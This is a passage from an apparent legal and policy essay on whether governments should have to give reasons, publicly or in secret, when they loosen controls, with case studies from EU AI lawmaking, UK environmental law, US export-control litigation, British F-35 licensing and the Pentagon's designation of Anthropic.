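The Commission answered that the Better Regulation rules are not binding law but tools that its departments should apply in proportion to the case, and that they expressly allow exceptions. Anjinho replied by citing a line of decisions in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority limits its discretion when it publishes rules for its own conduct. If it departs from those rules without good reason, it may breach principles such as equal treatment and legitimate expectations. These decisions come close to giving legal force to Schauer's point about commitment, though they apply to a published procedure and not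 to the reasons for a single decision.

She concluded that the failings together amounted to maladministration. She recommended that the Commission define urgency, record who requested and granted each exemption and why, and explain the exemption in the memorandum published with the proposal. She also wanted a procedure that would keep urgent lawmaking transparent and based on evidence.

The AI omnibus met those standards better than the farming proposal did. The Commission published its staff document with the proposal, invited anyone to submit evidence and explained why there was no impact assessment. But its explanation was that the changes were technical, so even a perfect definition of urgency would not have applied.

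### The Commission's reply, and its test for urgency

The Commission replied in February 2026. It maintained that all three cases had been urgent but agreed to "reflect" on clearer tests for urgency. Its other promises were firmer. Departments would have to justify requests for exemptions in detail, and the Commission would keep records of the exemptions it granted and explain them in the published memoranda. It would also publish analytical documents within three months, which was already the rule, and these would cover a minimum list of subjects.

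In April it published a policy paper on improving EU lawmaking that named four things it would consider in deciding whether a proposal was urgent:

- actual or expected shocks and crises, including in foreign relations,
- what might happen if it did not act immediately,
- legal deadlines, and
- "political context creating a need for urgent action".

The first three give an outsider something to check. The fourth could cover almost any proposal the Commission's leaders care about, which was the problem Anjinho had started with. The organisations that had complained to her wanted to limit urgency to well-defined situations like natural disasters and public health emergencies. That seems too narrow, since a legal deadline can be a good reason for speed. But officials often know about a deadline years ahead, and the Commission's list does not distinguish an unexpected event from a deadline the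 Commission has neglected.

Anjinho closed the cases on 23 June 2026, a week after the Parliament approved the AI omnibus. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she welcomed the reply as constructive overall but found it too general to show whether the Commission would fix the problems. The Commission had not finished revising the rules, so she could not judge how they would work. She saw no point in further inquiries for the moment and said she would watch future complaints.

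Several of her remaining doubts concern ways the Commission could keep its promises without changing much. The promise to record exemptions seemed to cover only requests that departments send upwards, but in her three cases senior officials and politicians had sent the instruction down. The February list of contents for analytical documents included a summary of stakeholders' comments, which the April list left out. The Commission now planned to rely mainly on calls for evidence, which it issues before settling on a policy, so people may never get to comment on the option it prefers. A three-month wait for the evidence is also still too long if legislators can finish in two.

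The April paper also introduced a category of "targeted initiatives", which improve how an existing law works without significantly altering its objectives. Anjinho could not tell how far the usual requirements would apply to them. The Commission described the AI omnibus in almost these terms, so a similar postponement could probably qualify as one. The complainants feared that assessments of such proposals would examine fewer kinds of impact, possibly leaving out effects on fundamental rights.

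### How much the EU courts would demand

The Court of Justice can annul an EU law that does not state reasons, but it requires little of general legislation. Legislators can usually meet the requirement by describing the situation that led them to act and what they hope to achieve. They do not have to justify each technical choice. The Court also treats whether reasons were given as a separate question from whether they are correct. The AI omnibus would very likely meet this standard because its recitals describe delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities.

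A challenger might do better by arguing that the law is disproportionate and that legislators lacked the evidence to judge its proportionality. The leading case is *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (C-482/17, decided in 2019). After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, the Commission had proposed tighter firearms rules without an impact assessment. The Czech government argued that legislators therefore could not have judged whether the rules were proportionate. The Court dismissed the challenge, holding that legislators may do without an impact assessment if they have enough other information to judge whether a measure is proportionate.

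The EU institutions must still be able to show that they considered the relevant facts. But the Court gives them broad discretion over political, economic and social choices, and normally intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. The firearms case was about tightening rules, but nothing in the test makes it stricter when rules are loosened.

The Delors Centre thinks the omnibus proposals are vulnerable even so. In its view, legislators who lower the protection of fundamental rights would probably have to show that more protective options were not feasible. The Commission's claim that there were no options to compare would then look careless. That argument seems stronger against the companion proposal, which would narrow existing data protection rights, than against the AI omnibus, which delays protections that nobody yet had. The Court could also consider the staff document,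 the consultation results and the undisputed fact that the standards were late.

An American agency that postponed a safety rule on this record would face a harder test under *State Farm*, but Congress would not, because it does not have to give reasons.

Few people could bring such a case in any event. Member states and EU institutions can challenge a law directly, but a private person or campaign group generally has to show that the law concerns them individually, and a law that postpones a rule for a whole industry rarely does. The deadline for direct challenges to the omnibus passed in October 2026. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system in 2027 would have to start a case in a national court, show that its outcome depends on whether the postponement is valid, and persuade the judges to refer that question to the Court of Justice.

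## A British law that makes ministers say whether protection is being weakened

EU legislators must give reasons for every law they pass, whether it tightens a control or loosens one. A narrower duty in section 20 of the *Environment Act 2021* (2021), in force since 10 May 2022, requires a British minister introducing an environmental bill to say whether it lowers existing protection. This is probably the closest existing model for a duty to give reasons specifically for loosening controls.

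### What the minister has to say

The duty applies when the minister in charge of a bill thinks it contains environmental law. Before second reading, the first full debate in each House of Parliament, the minister must publish one of two statements:

- in the minister's view, the bill will not reduce the level of protection provided by any existing environmental law, or
- the minister cannot say that, but the government wants the House to proceed with the bill anyway.

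UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2021) say a minister might choose the second option if, for example, new scientific evidence no longer justifies an old protection. A minister can therefore acknowledge that protection is being reduced without implying that anyone made a mistake.

Neither statement has to include a reason. The minister need not publish evidence, consult anyone or explain what the country gains from weaker protection. MPs who think the statement is wrong can say so in debate and vote against the bill, but no official body has to rule on whether it is true.

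Ministers can also weaken protection without making a statement, because the duty covers bills but not regulations, licences or decisions to stop enforcing a rule. They make a new statement when a bill reaches the second House, but not when they amend it after that. When comparing the old law with the new, a minister may count powers that the bill would create, even if nobody ever uses them. A minister could arguably replace a firm limit on river pollution with a power to set one, and still state that the bill did not reduce protection.

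### The Planning and Infrastructure Bill

In 2025 the government wanted to build 1.5 million homes and thought wildlife law was slowing it down. Under the Habitats Regulations, a developer whose project might harm a protected site had to assess the harm and arrange its own measures to deal with it, which could take years. The Planning and Infrastructure Bill would let developers pay a levy instead. Natural England, the government's conservation agency, would spend the money under an "environmental delivery plan" covering many projects at once.

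Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister and housing secretary, introduced the Bill on 11 March 2025. She stated on its first page that it would not reduce the protection provided by "any existing environmental law". NatureSpace's *Part 3 of the Planning & Infrastructure Bill* (2025), a legal opinion commissioned by a company that runs a newt conservation scheme, reproduces the argument the government published with the Bill. Officials argued that coordinated work over a wide area would do more for nature than separate measures for each project, and that ministers could approve a plan only if it brought an overall improvement. They did not say what would replace each of the old safeguards.

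Seven weeks later, the Office for Environmental Protection, the independent watchdog that the Environment Act created, wrote to Rayner. In its letter, *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025), it concluded that the Bill "would have the effect of reducing the level of environmental protection", which is almost word for word the opposite of her statement. The government had not asked for the watchdog's advice before introducing the Bill, according to Leigh Day, a law firm that represented campaigners against it.

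| Question | Existing law on the most strictly protected sites | The Bill as introduced | The watchdog's proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure must officials be? | Beyond reasonable scientific doubt that the project will not damage the site | Conservation measures are "likely" to outweigh the harm | Objective evidence without gaps, to the existing standard of certainty |
| Can work elsewhere make up for damage to a site? | Only if there is no alternative and an overriding public interest | Yes, without those limits | Avoid or reduce harm at the site first; work elsewhere only in exceptional cases |
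| When must that work take effect? | Usually before the damage | No deadline | A timetable in every plan |

The watchdog warned that, in an extreme case, the law could let a developer destroy an entire protected site in return for conservation somewhere else. It also noticed that the government, in its notes to the Bill, told ministers to assume that Natural England would carry out every measure in a plan. Ministers could therefore approve a plan that seemed adequate as written, despite evidence that it would fail.

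The government kept the statement but moved to amend the Bill. The housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, announced the changes on 17 July. Ministers would have to find that conservation measures will materially outweigh the harm, and Natural England could work away from the damaged site only if that did more for the species or habitat concerned. The Office for Environmental Protection replied the same day that the amendments "substantially allay our concerns", but that the Bill would still lower protection "in some respects".

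That autumn the House of Lords voted to confine the plans to problems such as water and air pollution, but the Commons removed the limit. The Bill became law in December 2025. The Wildlife Trusts, a group of conservation charities, still called the Act "deeply damaging" in *Evidence shows PM's plan to slash environmental protections is based on inaccuracies*.

By then a member of the Lords had asked why the government chose the first kind of statement when its watchdog had found a reduction. The government replied that this part of the Bill "will not reduce overall levels of environmental protection" (Parallel Parliament, *Planning*, 2025). But section 20 concerns the protection that existing laws provide, not overall levels. If a developer drains one protected wetland and pays to restore two others, nature may be better off overall, but the law that protected the first wetland now protects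 it less. The government could instead have addressed Rayner's statement by arguing that section 20 lets ministers count different measures that give equal or greater protection.

She could also have made the second statement and explained that weaker protection for single sites was worth accepting for better results across a region. The watchdog's July letter similarly described the policy as a deliberate shift that struck "a different balance of risk and opportunity". But section 20 has no option for a bill that lowers protection in some respects and raises it in others. A minister who admits any reduction gives opponents something to publicise and gets no official place to explain it, so the form of the duty discourages candour.

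### Why the Bill changed

In *Nature Restoration Fund*, the letter he sent with the amendments, Pennycook (2025) told the watchdog that the amendments responded directly to the points in its advice. He wrote that they also dealt with wider issues from the debates in Parliament, where he had twice promised to consider changes.

Lobbying and the watchdog's advice are hard to separate because campaigners used the advice immediately. Wildlife and Countryside Link's *The Planning & Infrastructure Bill represents environmental regression* (2025), published the same day as the advice, argued that ministers couldn't ignore such a verdict from "the Government's own watchdog".

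Rayner's statement probably helped a little. The watchdog introduced several of its proposals as ways "to secure government's intent of not reducing levels of protection". Ministers had announced that intent, so they could hardly reject the proposals by saying they wanted less protection. This is the kind of commitment Schauer describes. But the government had made the same promise in a working paper two months before the Bill, and the watchdog's power to advise comes from a different section of the Act, so the watchdog could have written much the same letter without section 20.

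Ministers don't always accept the Office for Environmental Protection's advice, either. In 2022 the previous government proposed a law letting ministers replace hundreds of environmental rules inherited from the EU. The watchdog asked Parliament to forbid any replacement that lowered protection, and to make ministers publish an assessment each time. Ministers refused to add a safeguard and offered verbal commitments instead, according to Green Alliance's *The fate of retained EU laws since Brexit* (2025). The watchdog complained about this after the law passed, but the environment secretary rejected its concerns, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Environment Secretary and Office for Environmental Protection at loggerheads*.

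The party governing in 2025 had promised voters it would restore nature, and its ministers needed the Lords, where they had no majority, to pass the Bill. Most likely, political pressure made them amend it, and the watchdog's letter largely determined what the amendments contained.

### Why the courts would not examine the statement

The campaign group Wild Justice asked the High Court to review Rayner's statement. It argued that she had given no legal explanation for her view, according to Leigh Day's *Environment campaigners call for scrutiny of Planning and Infrastructure Bill by MPs* (2025). On 7 November 2025 Mr Justice Mould refused to hear the case because of parliamentary privilege, the principle that courts do not question proceedings in Parliament.

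Francis Taylor Building's *Challenge to Planning and Infrastructure Bill Statement Not Justiciable, High Court Rules* (2025), from the chambers of barristers who acted for the government, sets out the judge's reasons. Ruling on the statement would have breached the separation of powers, risked interfering with free speech in Parliament and clearly interfered with the making of a law. Wild Justice recalls in *The Courts, the Lawyers, Parliament, Planning, Badgers and More* (2025) that the government's lawyer went further, arguing that the courts could do nothing even if a minister were proved to have known such a statement was inaccurate.

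The ruling is easy to defend, because a judge who called the statement wrong during the debates would have been taking part in them. A court accepted similar reasoning in a case about inheritance tax on farms, reported in 1 Crown Office Row's *David Manknell KC and Rajkiran Arhestey successful for the Speaker* (2026). The court thought that finding fault with how a bill was prepared, while Parliament was still considering it, would "cast a shadow" over it.

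Judges do review another duty in the same Act, which requires ministers to consider environmental principles when they make policy. The Court of Appeal confirmed in July 2025 that ministers who fail to do this at the right stage cannot make up for it with a later assessment, according to the Office for Environmental Protection's *OEP notes Court of Appeal decision on application of the EPPS*. Officials made most of the decisions to loosen AI controls in 2025 and 2026, and in Britain parliamentary privilege wouldn't protect decisions like those from judicial review. However, the environmental duty excludes defence and national security policy, which would probably cover many controls on AI chips.

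### Has any minister admitted a reduction?

Nobody seems to publish a count of section 20 statements, and there is no well-known case of a minister choosing the second kind. The lack of such cases is weak evidence of evasion, since ministers may have avoided bills that lower protection.

An early statement suggests that the duty requires little work. On 11 May 2022, the day after section 20 took effect, the government introduced a bill that would let ministers replace 17 sets of rules on assessing the environmental effects of projects. The minister stated that it would not reduce protection, although most of the new system would come in later regulations that nobody had yet written. The Office for Environmental Protection (2022) told MPs it did not know how the government had compared the old law with the new powers. It asked ministers to publish their analysis, for that bill and for future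 ones. Three years later, Rayner made her statement without publishing an analysis.

Ministers have been more candid under the Human Rights Act 1998, which has a very similar duty. A minister must state either that a bill is compatible with human rights or that the government wishes to proceed although the minister cannot say so. Ministers chose the second form for the Communications Bill in 2002, because they wanted to keep a ban on political advertising on television, and for two bills on asylum in 2023. (The courts eventually upheld the advertising ban.)

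One reason for the difference may be that a British court can later declare an Act incompatible with human rights, so a minister who falsely says a bill is compatible risks being contradicted by a judge. No court has to decide whether an Act has lowered environmental protection.

### Forbidding backsliding

The US Congress went further than asking for a statement when it dealt with water pollution. A permit under the Clean Water Act limits what a factory or sewage works may discharge. Since 1987, officials have generally been unable to renew or change a permit on looser terms unless a listed ground applies. The main grounds are:

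- the operator has substantially altered the plant,
- new information would have justified a looser limit from the start,
- officials made a technical mistake or misread the law,
- events beyond the operator's control made the change necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy, or
- the operator installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit.

Even then, officials may not go below the national standards in force or let the discharge breach the standards for the river itself.

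Officials have to match each of these grounds to facts about a particular plant, so they need much more than a minister's opinion. Revised regulations don't count as new information, so an agency can't loosen a permit just by citing a change in its own policy. The public can comment on a draft permit, and people who use the river can challenge the final one in court.

A ban on backsliding can also protect a bad rule. Congress passed a similar ban on weakening energy efficiency standards for appliances. In its last days, the Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be about 30% more efficient, and the Bush administration then cut the increase to about 20%. In *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the Energy Department could not weaken the stricter standard after publishing it. Under a similar ban for export controls, BIS could not lawfully have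 set aside the AI Diffusion Rule, which was also issued by an outgoing administration. Officials who know they can never loosen a rule may also choose a weaker one to begin with.

Comparing two discharge limits or two efficiency ratings is fairly simple, but it is much harder to say whether AI-enabled machinery will be less safe once the EU moves the requirements for it from the AI Act into machinery law. A ban on weakening AI rules would therefore cause many disputes about what counts as weakening.

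### New Zealand's opposite emphasis

New Zealand's Regulatory Standards Act, passed in November 2025, lists principles that legislation should follow. Some concern careful lawmaking, such as consulting people and expecting benefits to exceed costs. Others protect liberty and property, such as not taking or impairing property without good justification and fair compensation. Officials must check new laws against the principles, and the responsible minister has to explain any departure. A board can also examine laws, but its findings are not binding, and a law that departs from the principles is still valid.

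The Act covers repeals as well as new restrictions, but critics, including environmental groups and public-health academics, objected that the principles on liberty and property make a new protection harder to justify than its removal. Suppose a government restricts the use of AI in hiring. The minister may have to explain the restriction because it limits what companies may do with their own software. If a later government repeals it, companies regain that freedom, so the repeal does not conflict with those two principles, even if more applicants are wrongly rejected.

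Supporters of the Act answer that regulation often burdens a few owners to benefit everyone, and that ministers should have to acknowledge this. That is a fair demand, but the New Zealand principles draw attention to the people a rule restricts, whereas section 20 was written to draw attention to what a rule protects.

### What a statement can do without a checker

The unsupported sentence about improving national security in BIS's January 2026 chip rule is already close to a section 20 statement. If the law had required BIS to state whether it was weakening a control, BIS could have complied by publishing that same sentence. This would have helped critics somewhat by giving them a claim to quote and an official to question about it, but they would still have had to work out for themselves whether the claim was true.

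In 2025 the Office for Environmental Protection did that work for Parliament, clause by clause. It could publish advice without a request from ministers but, like the EU Ombudsman, couldn't stop a proposal. It also depended on the government it was checking. Green Alliance's *Environmental governance in the UK* (2025) reports that the environment department had capped the Office's staff at 65 full-time posts and given it less money than the Office said it needed.

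The watchdog could also read the whole Bill and all the existing law, and Parliament had months to act on its findings. A body checking a chip licence or a private letter about an AI model would first need access to documents that the government keeps secret.

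## When the reasons are secret

Officials who loosen a control sometimes have a good reason that they can't safely publish. BIS might approve a chip sale because an informant inside the buyer's company has confirmed who will use the chips. Commerce might release an AI model before a flaw it knows about is fixed, or suspend a rule in return for a concession that another government hasn't yet announced. Publishing the full reason could expose the informant, help attackers exploit the flaw, or ruin the deal. Officials forced to publish something might also make up a harmless reason, which would be worse than publishing nothing.

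This objection is serious, and clever drafting can't remove it. But it applies only to publishing reasons, and officials can record their reasons and show them to somebody without publishing them.

### Secret reasons that the law already requires

Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, shows in *Secret Reason-Giving* that American officials often give reasons in secret. Several of her examples come from statutes. She thinks public reasons are nearly always better, and defends secret ones only as an improvement on giving none.

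| Secret decision | What officials must write | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refuses a surveillance warrant | Each reason for the refusal | The judges who hear an appeal |
| The President tells only a few members of Congress about a covert operation | Why the others cannot know, with a further statement if this lasts beyond 180 days | Those few members |
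| The President changes the framework for using military force | The legal, factual and policy grounds for the change | Congressional committees |
| The President declines to penalise people who supply missile technology to Iran, North Korea or Syria | Why not | Congress |

The missile statute, passed in 2000, is the most relevant here. The President may decide not to impose its penalties, but must justify that decision and may do so in a classified document. BIS similarly declined to use a security control in the case of the AI Diffusion Rule.

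Many other secret reasons never leave the executive branch. Lawyers write them for policymakers, departments write them for one another, and diplomats use them to persuade allies. Officials also consider who may read them later, including the next administration. A former CIA lawyer told Deeks that he applied "the Washington Post test" to covert programmes, asking how Americans would react if the newspaper printed the details.

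### Which benefits survive

Having to give reasons still prompts a fair amount of reflection when those reasons are secret. An official still has to gather and organize arguments, and colleagues with other expertise can challenge them. Deeks thinks secrecy may even help, because people aren't performing for the public. But an official's secret readers are often superiors whose views she already knows, and according to Lerner and Tetlock's review, accountability does less to improve thinking in that situation.

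Secret reasons can also commit officials, to some extent, to deciding similar cases the same way. Deeks imagines a general who can release wartime detainees as he sees fit. If he writes down why he freed one prisoner, officials in other departments will expect him to treat the next similar prisoner the same way, or to explain why he didn't. This works only if other departments are involved in the decision. BIS doesn't need their agreement to send an is-informed letter, so a secret reason for withdrawing one might do little to constrain its later decisions.

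Accountability suffers most. When a judge or legislator reads a secret reason on the public's behalf, everyone else has to trust that reader, which Deeks calls "transitive trust". The judge or legislator may also care about different things, such as whether an action was legal when the public wants to know whether it was right. If only the executive branch reads the reasons, it may tolerate very bad ones. For example, officials relied for several years on secret Justice Department memoranda approving harsh interrogation methods. Deeks concedes that poor secret reasoning may be worse than none, because later officials treat it as precedent and outsiders cannot press them to correct it.

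Her main argument for writing reasons down even when they stay secret is that secret decisions have few other checks. If an ordinary agency published a rule without reasons, somebody would sue at once, but nobody can sue over a decision they have never heard of. A written reason therefore adds more when the decision is secret. For export controls, the contrast is weaker than she suggests, because ECRA also keeps most challenges to BIS's published rules out of court.

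Writing down reasons also creates a document that people can later request. The Obama administration's policy on targeted killings was originally top secret, but it became public after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials know this can happen, which gives some of them a reason to write less.

### The double black box

Deeks returned to the subject of secrecy in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, about the government's own use of AI for national security. *The Double Black Box*, a podcast about the book (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), describes the two boxes as government secrecy and AI systems that are hard to understand. Even a lawyer with every security clearance may be unable to trace the data behind an algorithm's recommendation. Members of Congress may not know that AI contributed to a failure, and so may not investigate it.

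Deeks proposes a statute on high-risk security uses of AI, with reports to Congress modelled on those for covert action and a joint committee to read them. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, doubts that the model fits. Reporting on covert action depends on having separate events to report, but an AI system on a battlefield may run continuously. Legislators may also lack the expertise to use what they receive. Deeks also worries that they may not want to examine these uses, since both parties see AI as central to competition with China.

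Patel's objection about continuous systems is weaker against a duty to explain loosening, because each licence, repeal or letter is a separate, dated event. The second black box is a bigger problem. Suppose officials release a model because it scored below some limit on a classified hacking test. They can record the score and the limit, and a committee can check both. But if nobody understands why the model behaved as it did, the committee can't tell, even from an honest and complete reason, whether it will behave the same way outside the test.

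### Britain's exception for the F-35

Britain has tried publishing an outline of its reasons and keeping the rest secret. Under one of its published criteria for arms exports, ministers will refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the items might be used in a serious violation of international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. When ministers issued the criteria in 2021, they reserved the right to take different measures in specific cases, "as may be announced to Parliament". A minister who departs from the criteria on that basis therefore has to say so publicly.

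On 2 September 2024 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, suspended about 30 export licences for equipment that Israel could use in Gaza. He made an exception for parts for the F-35, a fighter jet that Britain builds with the United States and six other countries. Israel buys the jet and draws on a shared pool of spares. Although the suspension tightened controls, the exception loosened them in that Reynolds allowed the exports even though the licensing criteria called for refusal.

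The UK Government's *Statement from the Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2024) gave an argument that a reader can follow:

1. Britain makes unique and critical parts for the F-35.
2. Because of how the partners run the programme, Britain cannot stop parts reaching Israel without disrupting supplies to everyone.
3. That disruption would damage NATO and support for Ukraine.
4. Exports to the programme will therefore continue, except for parts going directly to Israel.

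Most of the secret material related to step 2. The partners' agreement was not public, and neither were the details of British officials' conversations with the programme's managers.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception in the High Court. It asked why Britain couldn't tell the people running the spares pool not to send British parts to Israel. Keith Bethell, a senior defence official, answered for the government in an open statement that the partners could change the arrangements only by consensus, and gave the details in a closed statement (Males and Steyn, 2025, *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*).

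Closed evidence is material that the judges see but the challenger does not. A special advocate, a security-cleared barrister, read it and argued Al-Haq's side in a private hearing that took one afternoon. He accepted that the agreement did not let Britain unilaterally stop its parts from reaching Israel. The judges found, from the closed evidence, that Britain had no realistic chance of persuading all its partners to stop supplying Israel.

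Al-Haq had a stronger argument about how ministers had weighed the dangers on each side. Ministers had described in detail how leaving the programme would harm British and allied defence, but had not estimated how many violations in Gaza the jets might contribute to, or how serious these might be. The judges replied that ministers could rationally believe no such estimate would change their decision. English law requires a government to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, but the judges gave ministers "a high degree of deference" on national security.

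On 30 June 2025 the judges refused Al-Haq permission to bring the case. They would not decide whether the exports broke the Geneva Conventions, the Arms Trade Treaty or the Genocide Convention. Parliament had not made the relevant treaty duties part of domestic law, and the judges thought that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide whether to leave a vital defence programme.

The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November. Dingemans (2025), in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, relied heavily on Reynolds having openly set the criteria aside. Al-Haq wanted the court to consider whether Reynolds had applied them correctly, including the one about Britain's treaty obligations, but he hadn't claimed to apply them at all. His openness therefore made the decision harder to challenge, because the judges had no policy to hold him to.

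### What the announcement achieved

The exports continued, so nobody can say that publishing the reason changed the decision. GLAN, a legal network that supported the case, complained of "a shocking accountability gap". But people outside government learned much more than they would have from a licence alone.

First, they could argue about the actual trade-off. In *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal*, the Campaign Against Arms Trade objected that the government could give "no upper limit" to the crimes it would accept for the sake of the programme. It is fair to ask anyone who relies on step 3 whether there is a limit. Dingemans came close to confirming the campaigners' reading when he wrote that ministers could conclude that the need to supply the parts would always outweigh the risk.

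The lawsuit also reduced speculation about what the secret material contained. Males and Steyn, who had read the closed evidence, wrote in their public judgment that it included no further estimate of the likelihood or gravity of violations. Critics therefore know that ministers weren't relying on a reassuring secret study of the danger in Gaza.

Ministers also gave Parliament a stated limit to hold them to. In a later letter to a parliamentary committee, the UK Government repeated that the F-35 programme was "the only exception" and that it was still refusing licences for equipment that might be used in Gaza. MPs could cite that letter against the government if it approved some other part for use there.

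Al-Haq claimed a larger effect, saying its lawsuit had contributed to the suspension itself, according to Gulf Daily News' *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*. That's possible, since Al-Haq sued nine months before Reynolds acted, but officials had begun reviewing the licences two months before the suit.

The British rule applies whether ministers are stricter or looser than the criteria. Officials had also offered ministers the option of suspending every licence for the Israeli military, which went further than the criteria required. They advised that ministers would have to announce this to Parliament too, and explain the political signal they wanted to send.

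### How American judges treat secret grounds

When BIS has acted on classified information, its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Judicial review of agency action* (2020), applies. The government may show the material to the judge without showing it to the challenger or its lawyers, and the rule provides for no special advocate. The rule does not "confer or imply any right to review", so it is useful mainly in the few lawsuits that get past ECRA's bar.

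People can still ask for BIS's records under the Freedom of Information Act. BIS put the Chinese chipmaker YMTC and its Japanese subsidiary on the Entity List in December 2022. According to Husch Blackwell's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), in September 2023 the law firm asked for the final proposals behind that decision, and it sued after a year without getting them.

WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) reports that BIS then found 553 relevant pages and at first withheld all of them. It later released ten in full and 124 in part, then seven more. It argued that the rest was top secret and that releasing it would cause "grave damage" to national security. Judge John Bates ruled in October 2025 that this wasn't enough, because BIS had not explained why disclosure would do any damage.

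BIS also relied on ECRA's confidentiality section, but the judge thought it had taken "too expansive a view" of that section. He pointed out that the Commerce Department had once asked Congress to protect "all information" submitted under an earlier export law, and Congress had refused. But he didn't order BIS to release anything. He denied both sides' requests for judgment and declined, for the time being, to read the documents himself. Two years after requesting the documents, the law firm had all or part of about a quarter of the pages.

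YMTC had a strong motive to keep going, because BIS had restricted its business. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argues that BIS has kept widening what counts as national security when it lists foreign companies, without clearly justifying this. Listed companies can at least afford lawyers to challenge it. When officials loosen a control, someone else has to bring the case. The Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, did so over a sanctions licence that the Treasury Department had given to an oil company. The case began in 2020, and a judge denied both sides' motions in March 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Gov’t Accountability Project v. U.S. Dep’t of Treasury* (2025).

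A protective order is a middle course between showing documents only to the judge and releasing them to everyone. It typically lets the challenger's lawyers read material that they may not share with their client. The U.S. Court of International Trade used a confidential record under such an order in a case about a government list of companies accused of using forced labour. Protective orders suit commercial secrets better than intelligence.

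### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In early 2026 two American courts considered a security reason that the government had stated but barely documented. The government had used it to justify imposing a restriction rather than loosening one, so the cases show only what judges can do with such a reason when they have the power to review it.

According to the blog Notice & Comment, the dispute began when Anthropic refused to lift two limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI, one on lethal autonomous warfare and the other on surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In its brief to one of them, Anthropic (2026) noted that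 a determination dated 3 March did not reach it until 19 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin set one designation aside on 27 August. She wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's record was "slim". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Government lawyers had since backed away from much of what it said about risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, she found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

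The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. MeriTalk reports that when the court refused to pause the designation in April, it contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that Hegseth should have tried something less drastic first and that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

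The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the judges applied different statutes to somewhat different claims. In both courts the government had to defend its reason against an opponent, and in California the dates on its own documents weakened its case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticized Judge Lin's ruling for underestimating the military's needs, but agreed that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

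### Publishing part of a reason, or publishing it later

Some secrets need to be kept longer than others. A bargaining position loses its value once the deal is public, and a software flaw usually stops being dangerous some time after engineers repair it, but an informant may need protection for life. So the same form of disclosure won't suit every secret.

| Form | What it protects | What it loses |
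|---|---|---|
| Public summary with a classified annex | Sources, methods and sensitive details | Readers can't tell whether the deciding reason is in the annex |
| Delayed publication | Secrets that expire, such as a negotiating position | The public can't object before the decision takes effect |
| Report to a congressional committee | Nearly everything, if nobody leaks | Voters must trust members who can't tell them what they read |
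| Review by an inspector general | Nearly everything, including internal drafts | Usually speed, and any power to stop the decision |

The Trump administration used a summary and annex in 2018, when it had to explain changes to its framework for using force. It published its legal justifications for operations in seven countries and put more about targeting and detention in the annex. This can work well if somebody independent reads both parts, as the judges did with the F-35 evidence. Otherwise, officials can put every awkward fact in the annex.

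Publishing reasons after a delay is useful only if the delay is short. The United States automatically declassifies most secret records after 25 years, by which time an AI chip sold in 2026 will be long obsolete. In 2015 Congress created a quicker process for the surveillance court, requiring intelligence officials to review each opinion containing a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as practicable. Patel says these opinions, though partly blacked out, have shown the public how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. She takes this as evidence that the government could also say more about its security uses of AI than people commonly assume.

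A short delay would also suit decisions made for trade talks, such as the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

Secret reports to Congress can change minds. Deeks mentions classified briefings in the 1990s that won over at least one senator who had opposed sending troops to Bosnia. A member who remains unconvinced can do less, because she can't give the public her best arguments. The House committee overcame this problem for the chip licences, but only months after the approvals.

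An inspector general is a department's internal watchdog and can normally read its confidential files. The office is unusually well placed to catch a pretext because it can compare the official reason with earlier emails and drafts, without a lawsuit like the one over the census. But inspectors general mostly examine decisions already made, can only recommend changes, and depend on the government for staff and money. Patel warns that the current administration has been deeply cutting oversight staff, and favours an independent expert board with access to classified information.

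### Who decides what is secret

All four forms let officials hold back classified information, and officials decide what to classify. The executive order on classification forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. It also requires a reason for each decision to classify, but Deeks points out that citing the number of a category in the order, such as "section 1.4(b)", can be enough. She calls this "multiple choice" reason-giving and doubts that it improves decisions.

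A duty to publish reasons could make overclassification worse. If officials must publish every reason that isn't secret, they have more incentive to classify a weak one. BIS's first claim over the YMTC records was clearly too broad, since it later released some of them. BIS may have withheld the whole file because that was quicker than going through it, and nobody has shown that it was hiding anything embarrassing.

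Judge Bates's demand that BIS explain the harm disclosure would cause is a partial remedy, because officials will find it harder to justify withholding a whole document on that basis than a name or a figure in it. British ministers made a similar distinction between what to withhold and what to disclose when they kept the F-35 partners' agreement secret but told Parliament what the agreement prevented them from doing.

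## How a duty to explain could be designed, and the objections to it

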